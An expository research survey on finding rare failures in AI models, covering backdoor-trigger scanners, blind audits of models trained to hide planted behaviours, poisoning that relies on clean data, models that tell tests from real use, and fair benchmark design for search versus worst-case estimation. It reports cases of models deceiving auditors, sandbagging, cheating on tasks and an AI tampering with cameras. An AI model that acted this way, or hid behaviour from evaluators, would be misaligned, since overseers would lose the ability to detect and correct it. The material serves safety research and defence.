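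Since then, researchers have learned to recover some triggers without knowing them in advance. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings. The model often reproduces poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
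2. Collect the strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Put each string in front of ordinary prompts and measure its effect on the model. A real trigger usually makes the output more predictable and very different from the normal answer, and the model pays it little attention while processing the rest of the prompt.
4. Check whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's behaviour.

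The scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 models that wrote a fixed sentence and in 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Random guessing would have been impractical, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token strings.

The triggers also did not need to be exact. In the smallest model, any single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, so a tester could find the backdoor by trying each token in the vocabulary. Larger models varied in how much of the trigger they needed. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

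Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make a trigger more exact by training the model not to respond to near matches. The trigger could be a context or a writing style instead of a fixed string. The scanner also needs memorised examples, and a model that developed a hidden failure without poisoned data would have none to reproduce.

Some methods can detect a backdoor without a working trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one such method on an open reconstruction of a sleeper agent. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, although none of them set off the backdoor. A tester would know what kind of trigger to suspect but still not have an input that makes the model fail.

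Other methods detect the trigger when it appears in a prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers that used a sleeper agent's activations to distinguish almost perfectly between prompts that were about to cause misbehaviour and those that weren't. It also reports that a targeted form of latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

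### Blind audits

Testers often don't know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem using 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model flatters every user, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

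With ordinary chat access, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which had another model write many opening passages for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read the target's activations helped with some models but did worse overall than the best tools that used only its outputs. So reading a model's internals doesn't always beat search, even when the failure is hidden on purpose.

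The researchers had also made the models harder to audit. They searched for prompts that got a model to confess its behaviour, then trained it not to confess, which removed the confessions but left the behaviour in place. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviours from documents describing those behaviours. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and had been explicitly penalised for confessing during training.

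Most of these behaviours weren't rare, however. An investigator could see a flattering answer and not recognise flattery as the planted behaviour. Search may therefore be able to trigger some of the behaviours that were missed in this benchmark. A more capable investigator might also have done better.

Human auditors have had mixed results too. Sheshadri and colleagues recount a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams found a hidden objective that a model had learned in training. In another exercise, testers who could see only the models' outputs could not identify which models were deliberately underperforming.

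### Poison that needs clean data

Testing training data before use can also miss a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German, and a second model trained only on them never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists from the original model, written for other users or for nobody in particular, the second model answered in German 72% of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

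Their explanation is that the poisoned lists always appear together with the name, so the model can't tell which of the two goes with German. It is easier for training to link German to the lists, and ordinary questions contain no lists. The clean lists show that lists alone don't go with German, which leaves the name. In a simple statistical model of this process, the share of the trait that carries over to ordinary questions is

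L = 1/(1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The value q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1, while a and c are constants that reflect how strongly training resists each explanation. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching lists raises it to 76%, and adding the same amount of unrelated data has no effect.

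The same thing happened with a harmful trait. The training examples showed a model cheating on small tasks after a system prompt told it that only the grading mattered. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions when given that prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When the cheating examples made up only 20% of the data and the rest were honest answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7%. Under a normal prompt, it stayed at 4.5%.

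An auditor who trains a test model on only the suspicious data could therefore declare that data harmless. Training on the full mixture would avoid this mistake, but the auditor would still need to include the trigger in the test questions. Search could find the finished backdoor, since trying a list of common first names would be enough to find the trigger "Michael". Clarke and colleagues worked mainly with two small language models, and it's unclear how strong the effect is in large ones.

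### Models that recognise tests

For a model that misbehaves only in real use, the trigger is whatever convinces it that nobody is testing it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They showed each model 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked it which kind each one was. A model's score was how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%.

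The scores ranged from 76% to 89%. The newest model from each of the three closed developers scored highest in its family, with 89% for Claude Opus 4.6, 87% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 83% for GPT-5.4. Public transcripts may differ from any company's actual traffic, and the style of the model that wrote a transcript affected the results. The measurement also assumes that the models answered honestly.

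Another approach is to count how often a model mentions the possibility of a test in its written reasoning. According to Li and colleagues, the rate rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, *Overview*, an outside summary of its system card, reports a rate of about 29% of transcripts in an automated audit. The audits differ, so these percentages don't show a trend. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic found more such comments from Opus 4.8 than from Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7, though one of its measures showed the opposite.

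These counts are lower bounds because a model can recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, says that the model mentioned tests less than its predecessor but could often tell tests from deployment even when it didn't mention them.

Recognising a test matters for safety only if it changes what the model does. The experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less after a line about measuring agent behaviour suggests that recognition sometimes has this effect. Li and colleagues also cite studies in which changing the activations linked to recognising tests changed the models' safety-relevant behaviour. Testers can therefore suppress these activations and see whether a model behaves worse, without having to imitate real use perfectly.

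How well ordinary tests work depends on how often the model mistakes a test for real use. Suppose it misbehaves whenever it believes a situation is real, and it makes this mistake in one test in 1,000. Testers who run 10,000 tests would see it misbehave about ten times. If it makes the mistake in only one test in ten million, they would have a 0.1% chance of seeing any misbehavior. Across all transcripts, current models are wrong far more often than that, but a cautious model could misbehave only when it was most certain that the situation was real.

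### What training against search leaves behind

Even if search-resistant failures are rare at first, training against the failures that search finds could make the resistant ones a larger share of those that remain. Suppose a model has 1,000 separate failures. Each round of testing has a 90% chance of finding each of 990 failures and a 1% chance of finding each of the other ten, and developers fix whatever they find. After three rounds, about one of the 990 remains, along with nearly all of the other ten. The hard-to-find failures have gone from 1% of the total to about 90%, and a further round of testing that found nothing would reveal little about them.

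The model is still much safer, with about 11 failures instead of 1,000, so fixing failures is worthwhile even though the argument gives a reason to distrust the last clean test result. In the example, training never creates a hard-to-find failure. *Sleeper Agents* suggests that training can create one, because adversarial training turned a behaviour with many triggers into one with fewer.

But the example also assumes that fixing one failure has no effect on the others, which is often false. Adversarial training made the small digit network that Carlini and colleagues checked harder to fool on average, even with attacks that weren't used in training. Nasr and colleagues say that this kind of benefit requires searching for new attacks during training, rather than reusing a fixed set of old ones. Even then, a model can learn to block the search instead of becoming harder to fool, as happened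 with gradient masking in image classifiers.

### Would ordinary training build a lock?

The cases in which search provably fails involve something like a cryptographic lock, and there is no obvious reason ordinary training would produce one. Gradient descent improves a network through many small changes that each have to reduce the error on the training data. A partly built hash function doesn't help the network recognise a secret input, so the steps towards a complete one wouldn't reduce the error. A lock that never opens during training also has no effect on the error, so nothing would favour a network with one over a simpler network without it.

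The experiments with planted backdoors support this objection. Even triggers that someone created deliberately tend to be loose. In Kaneko's experiments, models failed to learn a rule from examples when a secret key made the rule cryptographically hard. If deliberate poisoning can't teach a model such a rule, training on ordinary text is unlikely to do so by accident.

The objection doesn't apply to an attacker who controls the training process or edits the weights directly, because cryptographers have already described undetectable backdoors for that case. It also doesn't fully cover a capable model that is trying to avoid detection. Such a model wouldn't need a lock in its weights, because it could multiply two numbers to check whether they are the factors of RSA-2048, or run ordinary software to verify a digital signature. Training would only have to produce the general ability and a reason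 to use it this way, and the reason is the more doubtful of the two. None of the experiments above shows a model doing this without being trained or told to.

Even without cryptography, a failure can escape every practical search if the testers are much weaker than the model or can't imitate the situation that triggers the failure. An accidental cryptographic lock is therefore much less likely than a model that fails only when its input contains convincing evidence of real use. Such a model might pass all its tests, but ordinary users would eventually supply that evidence. Developers who monitor real use could then catch the failure, though perhaps only after it has done harm.

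## Which benchmark settings test worst-case methods fairly?

The fairest benchmarks get their right answers from how the test was built, so nobody has to find a failure first. They also include cases that each side expects to lose. Few benchmarks do both. Many take their answers from failures that people have already found, which favours search. Planting failures avoids this bias, but a single design choice can then determine which side wins.

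### Where the right answers come from

The easiest way to build a benchmark with known answers is to use failures that people have already found, such as old bugs or successful attacks. Some kind of search found each of these, so the benchmark leaves out the failures that search misses, which are the ones worst-case methods are meant to catch. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, warn that known bugs may also favour small improvements on the tools that found them.

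A very large random sample is less biased, but it still can't measure the rarest outputs. The 4.3 billion runs behind Wu and Hilton's benchmark could measure probabilities only down to about one in a billion. Search therefore won on rare outputs that sampling could still measure, and the benchmark did not test rarer ones.

A designer can instead plant failures and make them as rare as she likes. Depending on the design, supporters of search may then rightly object that she planted only failures that search can't find, or supporters of worst-case methods may rightly object that she planted failures that search finds too easily.

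### One trigger, three designs

Suppose a model fails only when an input meets four independent conditions, and each condition holds for one in 1,000 random inputs. Then one in 10¹² random inputs makes the model fail.

In the first design, the model's output shows when the input meets each of the four conditions, so a searcher can keep that part of the input while she changes the rest. She needs about 1,000 tries per condition, or 4,000 in total. In the second design, the output shows nothing until the input meets all four conditions, so she needs about 10¹² tries, which would take about 32 years at 1,000 tries a second.

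Suppose an analyst can see inside the model whether an input meets each of the four conditions. She runs 100,000 random inputs, finds the share that meets each condition (about 100 inputs each), and multiplies the four shares to estimate the failure rate. Each share is typically off by about 10%, so her estimate is off by about 20%. It is equally accurate in both designs. In the first design, search needs far fewer runs than she does to find a failure, but in the second it needs ten million times as many.

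The second contest isn't fair, though, because the analyst can see inside the model and the searcher can't. With the same view, the searcher could again meet the conditions one at a time. For estimation to win on equal terms, seeing the conditions must not help anyone meet them. A third design achieves this by making each condition depend on a scrambled version of the whole input, as a hash does. Any change to the input then resets all four conditions. The table shows roughly how many runs each approach needs, assuming that nobody can reverse the scrambling:

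| Design | Search using outputs only | Search using the internals | Estimate using the internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output reveals each condition | 4,000 | 4,000 | 100,000 |
| Output reveals only the failure | 10¹² | 4,000 | 100,000 |
| Any change resets every condition | 10¹² | 10¹² | 100,000 |

In the third design, the designer can calculate the failure rate without knowing any input that causes the failure. But there is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce such scrambling, so a win in this design would show that estimation can work without showing that real models need it.

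The estimate would be far too low if the conditions sometimes occurred together for a common reason, as in ARC's example with three conditions. A fair benchmark should include such a case because estimation ought to lose to search there.

### Planted bugs and real bugs

LAVA, a tool from 2016, plants bugs in ordinary programs automatically. It runs a program on a sample input and looks for input bytes that hardly affect what the program does. It then picks a point on the path the program took and inserts code there that corrupts the program's memory if those bytes equal a chosen number. The designer therefore knows where every planted bug is and how to trigger it.

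Bundt and colleagues spent more than 80 years of processor time running eight fuzzers on 20 programs with planted bugs, most of them from LAVA. In 24-hour runs, the fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 bugs. Given a list of the constants that appear in each program, it found 655, because most of the bugs were guarded by a check for a single 32-bit number and the list contained those numbers. Most fuzzing papers don't report whether they used such a list, even though it can change AFL's results this much.

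LAVA's later bugs require three values from the input to satisfy an equation such as xy − z = C, which was meant to make them harder to find. Several fuzzers got around this by setting x and y to zero, which left only z to find. QSYM, the fuzzer that did best overall, uses a constraint solver, which is well suited to bugs defined by short equations. *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) describes a similar bias in EvilCoder, another bug-planting tool. EvilCoder uses static analysis, which examines code without running it, to decide where bugs can go. The limitations of that analysis affect which bugs it plants, which may distort a comparison of other static analysis tools.

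The programs in Bundt and colleagues' study also contained at least 50 publicly reported real bugs, and no fuzzer found any of them. This result overstates how much harder real bugs are to find than planted ones. Most of the real bugs are visible only with a memory checker, which the researchers hadn't turned on, and 17 required command-line options that they hadn't used. People had also fuzzed some of these programs for years, so the easy bugs were probably gone.

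The location of the bugs is stronger evidence. In three programs with known real bugs, 172 of the 204 planted bugs were at most one step away from code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. LAVA can plant a bug only along a path that some sample input already takes. By contrast, a fuzzer had to get through at least two functions outside the easily reached code to reach two real bugs in a program that identifies file types. Success on LAVA's bugs is therefore weak evidence of success on real ones.

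The Magma benchmark uses real bugs instead. Its developers take fixed bugs and put them back into recent versions of the same programs. For each bug, they add a small check that records whether an input reaches the faulty code and whether it triggers the bug by meeting the conditions for the failure. In *The Impact of Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026) ran three fuzzers for 24 hours on the latest version, which has 127 bugs in nine programs. AFL++ triggered 40 bugs, Honggfuzz 28 and libFuzzer 10. Together they reached the faulty code of 77 bugs but triggered only 43. A score based on code coverage would have counted the other 34 as successes.

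Magma's bugs are realistic, but they are still a selected sample because someone had to find each one. Magma also takes a lot of upkeep. By the time the developers updated it in 2025, code changes had made 57 of the previous version's 138 bugs unusable without modification.

### Counterexamples hidden from attacks

In the 2023 neural network verification competition, a tool called Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set about vision transformers, a type of image classifier. No other tool found a counterexample, so nobody could contradict it. The proofs later turned out to be invalid because of a problem with an external solver. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built a benchmark to catch such errors. They plant counterexamples in four steps:

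1. Choose a random point near the edge of the permitted range around an input, and give it a wrong label.
2. Train the network to give that point the wrong label, but only by a small margin, because a large margin makes the point easier for attacks to find.
3. At the same time, train the network to resist the 300 most recent attacks on each input.
4. Attack the finished network much harder, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each and with AutoAttack. Discard every planted counterexample in a range where an attack succeeds.

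Of 260 planted counterexamples in 26 small networks, 206 survived. In two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely, changing a planted counterexample by less than 0.001 was typically enough for the network to label it correctly, although the permitted changes were as large as 0.2 or 0.5. Hiding the counterexamples took deliberate effort, and none stayed hidden when the researchers used only the latest attack in step 3, as ordinary adversarial training does.

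The benchmark exposed bugs in three established verifiers. Marabou's 2023 version reported proofs for 19 of 20 false properties of vision transformers. The other two, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, shared a library that silently miscalculated the bounds for certain layers. The library's developers fixed the bug after seeing the examples.

SoundnessBench is a good test of whether a verifier's proofs are valid, but it would not compare proof and search fairly. Zhou and colleagues kept only the counterexamples that strong attacks had missed, so those attacks score zero by construction. This selection helps test verifiers because many of them try a quick attack first, and if that attack succeeded, the code that constructs proofs would never run.

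At least one method can find counterexamples of this kind. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results on a newer set of 60 such problems. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, while most verifiers in the 2024 study had found few or none, though on different networks. The new set also included at least 14 true properties, whereas every problem in the 2025 set had a counterexample, as Kaulen and colleagues stated in that year's report. A developer who knows that every problem has a counterexample can avoid wrong answers by never reporting a proof.

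Another set in the 2026 competition, SAT ReLU, establishes the correct answers without attacking or verifying the networks, so they favour neither method. Its designer generates 100 random logic puzzles, 50 with a solution and 50 without, and converts each into a network that fails only on inputs that solve the puzzle. Whether a network can fail therefore depends on whether its puzzle has a solution. Four tools solved all 100 problems. Two others found all 50 counterexamples but proved none of the true properties, a weakness that a set containing only problems with counterexamples would not have revealed. The drawback is that the networks are entirely artificial.

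### Contests to find backdoors

The results of backdoor-detection contests also depend on what the organisers plant and how they score entries. In a contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, entrants received a language model with 1,000 planted triggers, each of which made it write a particular text. They were given the texts and had to find the triggers. The best teams found inputs that produced the right text nearly every time, but these inputs scored only about 0.16 out of 1 for similarity to the planted triggers, roughly what random sentences of the same kind would score.

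Search had thus found other inputs with the same effect. It nearly always worked for a developer who wants to know whether any input can make the model write a certain text, but it was almost useless for an investigator who wants to know which phrase the attacker chose.

Javier Rando and colleagues ran a contest in 2024 with five versions of a language model, each with a secret phrase that switched off its safety training. The best teams found phrases that worked almost as well as the planted ones. Some teams narrowed the search by comparing how the five models represented each token, because the tokens that differed most were likely to belong to a secret phrase. An auditor with only one suspect model could not make this comparison.

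In TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, entrants instead had to say whether each model had a backdoor. They trained detectors on supplied models labelled as clean or backdoored, then submitted the detectors for testing on hidden models. This task suits worst-case methods because a detector can do well without finding a trigger. But a detector that does well may only have learned to recognise traces of the organisers' planting procedure, and an attacker could use a different procedure. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues showed in 2022 that backdoors became harder for a wide range of detectors to spot when the attacker trained the network to resemble clean ones.

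### Run lengths, repetitions and baselines

Even with suitable failures, a comparison can give the wrong result if the testers run it badly. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, examined 32 papers on fuzzing and found problems in the experiments of every one. They then compared AFL with AFLFast, a modified version, and showed how strongly the result depends on the set-up. The table gives the number of crashing inputs in two programs, nm and gif2png:

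| Set-up | AFL | AFLFast |
|---|---|---|
| nm, one run each | about 1,200 | about 800 |
| nm, median of 30 runs | 400 | about 1,250 |
| nm, with small sample files to start from | 23 | 24 |
| gif2png, after 13 hours | 0 | nearly 40 |
| gif2png, after 24 hours | 39 | 52 |

A researcher who ran each fuzzer once on nm could have concluded that AFL was better, although the median of 30 runs favoured AFLFast by a factor of three. The time limit could also reverse the result. In one comparison on nm, AFL was significantly ahead after six hours but behind after 24. Of the 32 papers, nearly three-fifths appeared to compare single runs, and 11 used time limits of less than five or six hours.

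Counting crashes is also misleading, because many inputs can trigger the same bug. Klees and colleagues found that nine bug fixes dealt with all 57,142 crashing inputs they had collected that AFL's method classified as "unique". AFLFast produced many more "unique" crashes than AFL but was only slightly more likely to find more bugs. *Magma* (2020) also reports that crash counts are often misleading.

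Klees and colleagues recommended comparing fuzzers against a relevant baseline, running many trials of at least 24 hours each, applying a statistical test and counting actual bugs. Six years later, *SoK* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers and found that researchers often ignored this advice. Klees and colleagues had used 30 trials, but the later papers typically used between three and 20, and many skipped the statistical test. Most (61%) used no standard benchmark. Of the 753 target programs, 576 appeared in only one paper, which makes results hard to compare. Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce eight of the papers and couldn't fully confirm their claims.

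### What a fair comparison needs

The methods being compared should have the same amount of computation and the same access to the model, but computation is hard to count. In Wu and Hilton's benchmark, QLD could reuse its runs for every target and the samplers couldn't, so a benchmark designer has to decide whether to test the methods on one target or hundreds. In Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge, AIcrowd let entrants use outside software and counted its running time as part of their computation. In Phase 2 it banned such software so that it could count every entrant's computation in the same way.

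The baseline should be tuned as carefully as the new method, but poor tuning casts doubt on the result mainly when the baseline loses. Wu and Hilton's importance samplers won without careful tuning, so better tuning would probably have widened their lead. ARC's later test of cumulant propagation on rare events left out importance sampling, and including it could have changed which method won. Weak baselines have made methods on both sides look better than they were. Better settings for an old certified-training method removed most of a newer method's lead, and stronger attacks broke defences that had looked secure.

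Researchers should also fix their settings before they see the test results, as Wu and Hilton did. This matters more for estimates than for attacks, because a failing input is genuine even if the attacker tried 1,000 settings to find it. A fair count of the attacker's computation must still include all 1,000. An estimator that matches the known answers after 1,000 adjustments may fit only those answers, and could be badly wrong on a model whose failure rate nobody knows.

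A benchmark should include cases that each side is predicted to lose. ARC's tests of cumulant propagation partly met this standard by including deeper networks, where the method did worse than sampling. SAT ReLU meets it by including equal numbers of true and false properties. Wu and Hilton's benchmark does not, because it has no outputs that search was expected to miss. They could have added a small network like the one in the third design above, with a failure rate that follows from its construction. QLD might have failed there too, since it has no information about where to look for the four conditions, but the result would still have been useful.

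Finally, the choice of scoring rule shouldn't decide the winner. On the 2026 SoundnessBench problems, α,β-CROWN gave 59 right answers and one wrong one, while another verifier, Vibecheck, gave 53 right answers and no wrong ones. The competition deducted 150 points for a wrong answer, so Vibecheck won by 530 points to 440. α,β-CROWN would have won with any deduction below 60 points. A heavy penalty makes sense for tools that claim to prove safety, but readers should know that it determined the ranking.

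Researchers can check whether a ranking depends on the scoring method by scoring the same results in several reasonable ways. The check should cover every step between a method's raw answer and its final score, because Wu and Hilton's ranking stayed the same under a second measure of error but changed without their correction.

### Changing the settings after a loss

After Phase 1, AIcrowd changed the networks in a way that favoured cumulant methods. Whether this was legitimate depends on what people conclude from Phase 2. Testing a method where its theory predicts success is a normal part of developing it, as long as the claim is limited to those settings. A good Phase 2 result would support the claim that cumulant methods do well in wide, shallow networks, but it wouldn't undo the Phase 1 result or show that the best algorithms avoid sampling in general.

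Another reason to change the networks' shape, regardless of who lost, is that Phase 2 is probably closer to the models that safety researchers care about. The ratio of depth to width was 1/8 in Phase 1 and 1/64 in Phase 2. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which gives a ratio of 1/128. The comparison is rough because each GPT-3 layer does more than a layer in the contest. AIcrowd didn't give this reason, and it would have been more convincing if the organisers had chosen the shape on this basis before Phase 1.

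The verification competition made a change that is easier to defend, because anyone could have recognised the flaw it fixed without knowing which tools the flaw helped. The organisers used to accept counterexamples whose inputs fell slightly outside the stated limits, to allow for rounding errors. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could then correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. From 2026, the input has to lie exactly within the stated limits.

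Zhou and colleagues plan to retrain SoundnessBench's networks if a new attack finds the hidden counterexamples. This keeps the benchmark useful for catching invalid proofs, but it would make the benchmark unfair for comparing proofs with search. Retraining after every successful attack would ensure that search always lost.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that a theory revised after a failed prediction should predict something new, and that at least some of its new predictions should come true. Before Phase 2, ARC could have published the ratio of depth to width at which it expected cumulant methods to overtake sampling. A result close to that figure would have been good evidence for the theory behind the method, whoever won the prize. If a method's supporters instead narrow the settings after each loss without making such a prediction, the method may eventually win on a benchmark without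 supporting any claim about the models people want to audit.

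## How much should a lost benchmark count against a worst-case method?

A lost benchmark is a strong reason not to rely on a worst-case method today, but often only a weak reason to stop working on it. Its supporters expect it to help with failures that search can't find, so a loss on failures that search finds easily is unsurprising. A loss on failures that search struggles to find would be much stronger evidence against the method, but ARC hasn't published a comparison of its estimators with search on such failures.

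### Updating on a loss

Suppose a method has an even chance of being useful, meaning that a developed version would catch failures in real AI models that search misses. It then loses an ordinary benchmark, in which search can find the failures. If a useful method would lose such a benchmark 80% of the time and a useless one 95% of the time, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the method is useful after all:

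(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 46%.

The loss hardly changes the odds, because both kinds of method usually lose. On a benchmark with search-resistant failures, a useful method should usually win. If it would lose only 20% of the time and a useless one 90%, a loss lowers the chance to about 18%. The table adds what a win would do:

| Benchmark | Useful method loses | Useless method loses | Chance useful after a loss | Chance useful after a win |
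|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 95% | 46% | 80% |
| Search-resistant failures | 20% | 90% | 18% | 89% |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of the four loss rates. Benchmark designers could get better estimates. To learn how often useless methods lose, they could enter sham methods, such as one that ignores the network and always guesses the same probability. For useful methods, they could plant a failure, give an estimator the correct explanation of it, and see how often the estimator still loses to search.

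Sham entries matter most on the search-resistant benchmark. Search estimates a probability of zero there, so a constant guess might score better without detecting anything. If useless methods lost only half the time, a win would raise the chance that a method works to 62% instead of 89%.

Five independent losses on ordinary benchmarks would lower the chance from 50% to 30%. But losses are rarely independent, and five with the same cause are little more informative than one. The starting probability also matters. Someone who gave the method a 10% chance would lower that to 8.6% after one loss on an ordinary benchmark, or to 2.4% after one loss on search-resistant failures.

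Wu and Hilton's benchmark was an ordinary one, so by these figures QLD's loss should have changed few minds about the wider research programme. The loss in the first phase of the White-Box Estimation Challenge should count for more. That contest had no search-resistant failures either, but ARC had announced beforehand that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling. If a useful approach would have lost the contest only half the time, the loss lowers a 50% chance that the approach is useful to 34%. But ARC's prediction was about the best possible algorithms, and entrants had only a few months to find them, so the loss probably deserves less weight than that.

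### What the people involved conclude

Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, explained in 2021 why he works on theory first. He proposes a way to train an AI, then looks for a plausible story in which that training produces a system that deliberately deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he repairs the proposal or drops it, even if the story may never come true. In one example, an AI predicts the video that would follow from each possible plan, and people rate the videos. The AI understands the world better than the raters, so it picks a plan that tampers with the cameras and produces a wonderful video.

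Thinking of a story in which a proposal fails is quicker than running an experiment, and a proposal that survives every such story should also work on AI systems nobody has built yet. Christiano put the chance of finding such a proposal at 25–50%. He also thought there was about an even chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and only empirical work would matter.

On this view, losing a benchmark doesn't refute a method, because the loss doesn't explain how the method could fail in the worst case. But Christiano also rejects any proposal that would leave the resulting AI unable to compete with an AI trained without the proposal. A method that needs far too many resources fails that requirement, so results about resource use can still count against it.

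In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, ARC's executive director, gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Many of these methods could fail together, so he wants a backup that works differently. ARC's plan assumes that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely, and that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network, which he considers less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, and estimates that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

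None of these reasons depends on ARC having won a benchmark. Christiano says ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard.

ARC responded to QLD's loss by returning to simpler problems. In one of the first, Hilton and his colleagues estimated how often all the output neurons of a one-layer network with random weights would be active at once. As both methods used more computation, their estimator's error fell slightly faster than random sampling's. Hilton warned that the comparison treated one random sample and one term of a formula as the same amount of computation, although a term takes more. He also agreed that the strongest form of ARC's conjecture requires beating every kind of sampling, including importance sampling, and that ARC hadn't shown this for realistic language models.

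David Matolcsi, who spent a year at ARC, likes the 2024 experiment but calls it a negative result for ARC's methods. His bigger doubt is whether the ambitious version is possible at all. One example is estimating the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words from a dictionary, writes at least 100 words and ends with a threat to kill the reader. A story could reach that ending in countless unlikely ways, and Matolcsi sees no way to add up their probabilities. If the model can search the web as it writes, the probability also depends on what it finds there.

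These doubts would be almost as strong if QLD had won, because a win on single tokens in tiny models is weak evidence about stories from ChatGPT. Matolcsi wrote before ARC published its results on wide random networks, but those results don't cover trained models, which are his main concern. He is more hopeful about experiments with much simpler tools. An estimate could help developers train a model to misbehave less even if it were too inaccurate to serve as a real probability.

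The general case for search comes from computer scientist Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods built on human knowledge. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go 20 years later, and statistical methods won in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation becomes available.

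Search for rare outputs has kept improving. In July 2026, Dorman and colleagues reported a 10⁸-fold gain over direct sampling. An advocate of worst-case methods who compares them with the search methods of 2024 is therefore using an outdated baseline.

However, Sutton's argument is about hand-built knowledge, and ARC wants to learn its explanations by gradient descent. QLD fits his description of a losing method better, because its designers decided by hand to split the activations into two parts. His examples also come from tasks in which a program's improvement can be measured, whereas someone guessing a random 128-bit password gets no sign that she is getting closer. If she can make 10¹² guesses this year and twice as many each year after that, it will be about 88 years before she can try every password within a single year.

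### The simplex method

Linear programming is a well-documented case of a method with poor worst-case guarantees beating one with good guarantees. A linear program is the problem of finding the best plan under a set of limits. Suppose a workshop earns €3 per chair and €2 per stool, and can make at most three chairs and at most four items in all. The possible plans form a shape whose four corners are nothing, three chairs, three chairs and a stool, and four stools, and the best plan is always at a corner.

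The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, moves from corner to corner as long as the result improves. Here it goes from nothing (€0) to three chairs (€9) to three chairs and a stool (€11), and stops because both neighbouring corners earn less. On real problems, the number of steps typically grows in proportion to the size of the problem. But in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed a distorted cube on which a standard version of the method visits every corner, about 10¹⁵ of them in 50 dimensions.

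In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method always finishes in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In practice it couldn't compete with the simplex method. Five years later, Narendra Karmarkar introduced an interior-point method that also had a polynomial guarantee, and variants of it matched the simplex method and sometimes beat it. The ellipsoid method's failure therefore didn't show that worst-case guarantees were useless in practice.

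Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, offered an explanation of why the simplex method is usually fast. An adversary chooses the hardest program x they can think of, and then small random noise changes its numbers. If T is the running time, g is random noise and σ sets its size, smoothed analysis measures

max over x of the average of T(x + σg).

With no noise, this measure is the ordinary worst case, and with so much noise that x hardly matters, it is the average case. Spielman and Teng proved that for noise levels in between, a version of the simplex method takes polynomial time on average. A small random change to a linear program that the method solves very slowly therefore almost always produces one it solves faster.

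The first bound was far too loose to predict real running times. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) gives it as proportional to σ⁻³⁰d⁵⁵n⁸⁶ for d variables and n limits, so doubling the number of limits multiplies it by about 8 × 10²⁵. The paper's own bound on the number of steps is proportional to σ^(−1/2) · d^(11/4) · log(n)^(7/4), which rises by only 18% when the number of limits goes from 1,000 to 2,000.

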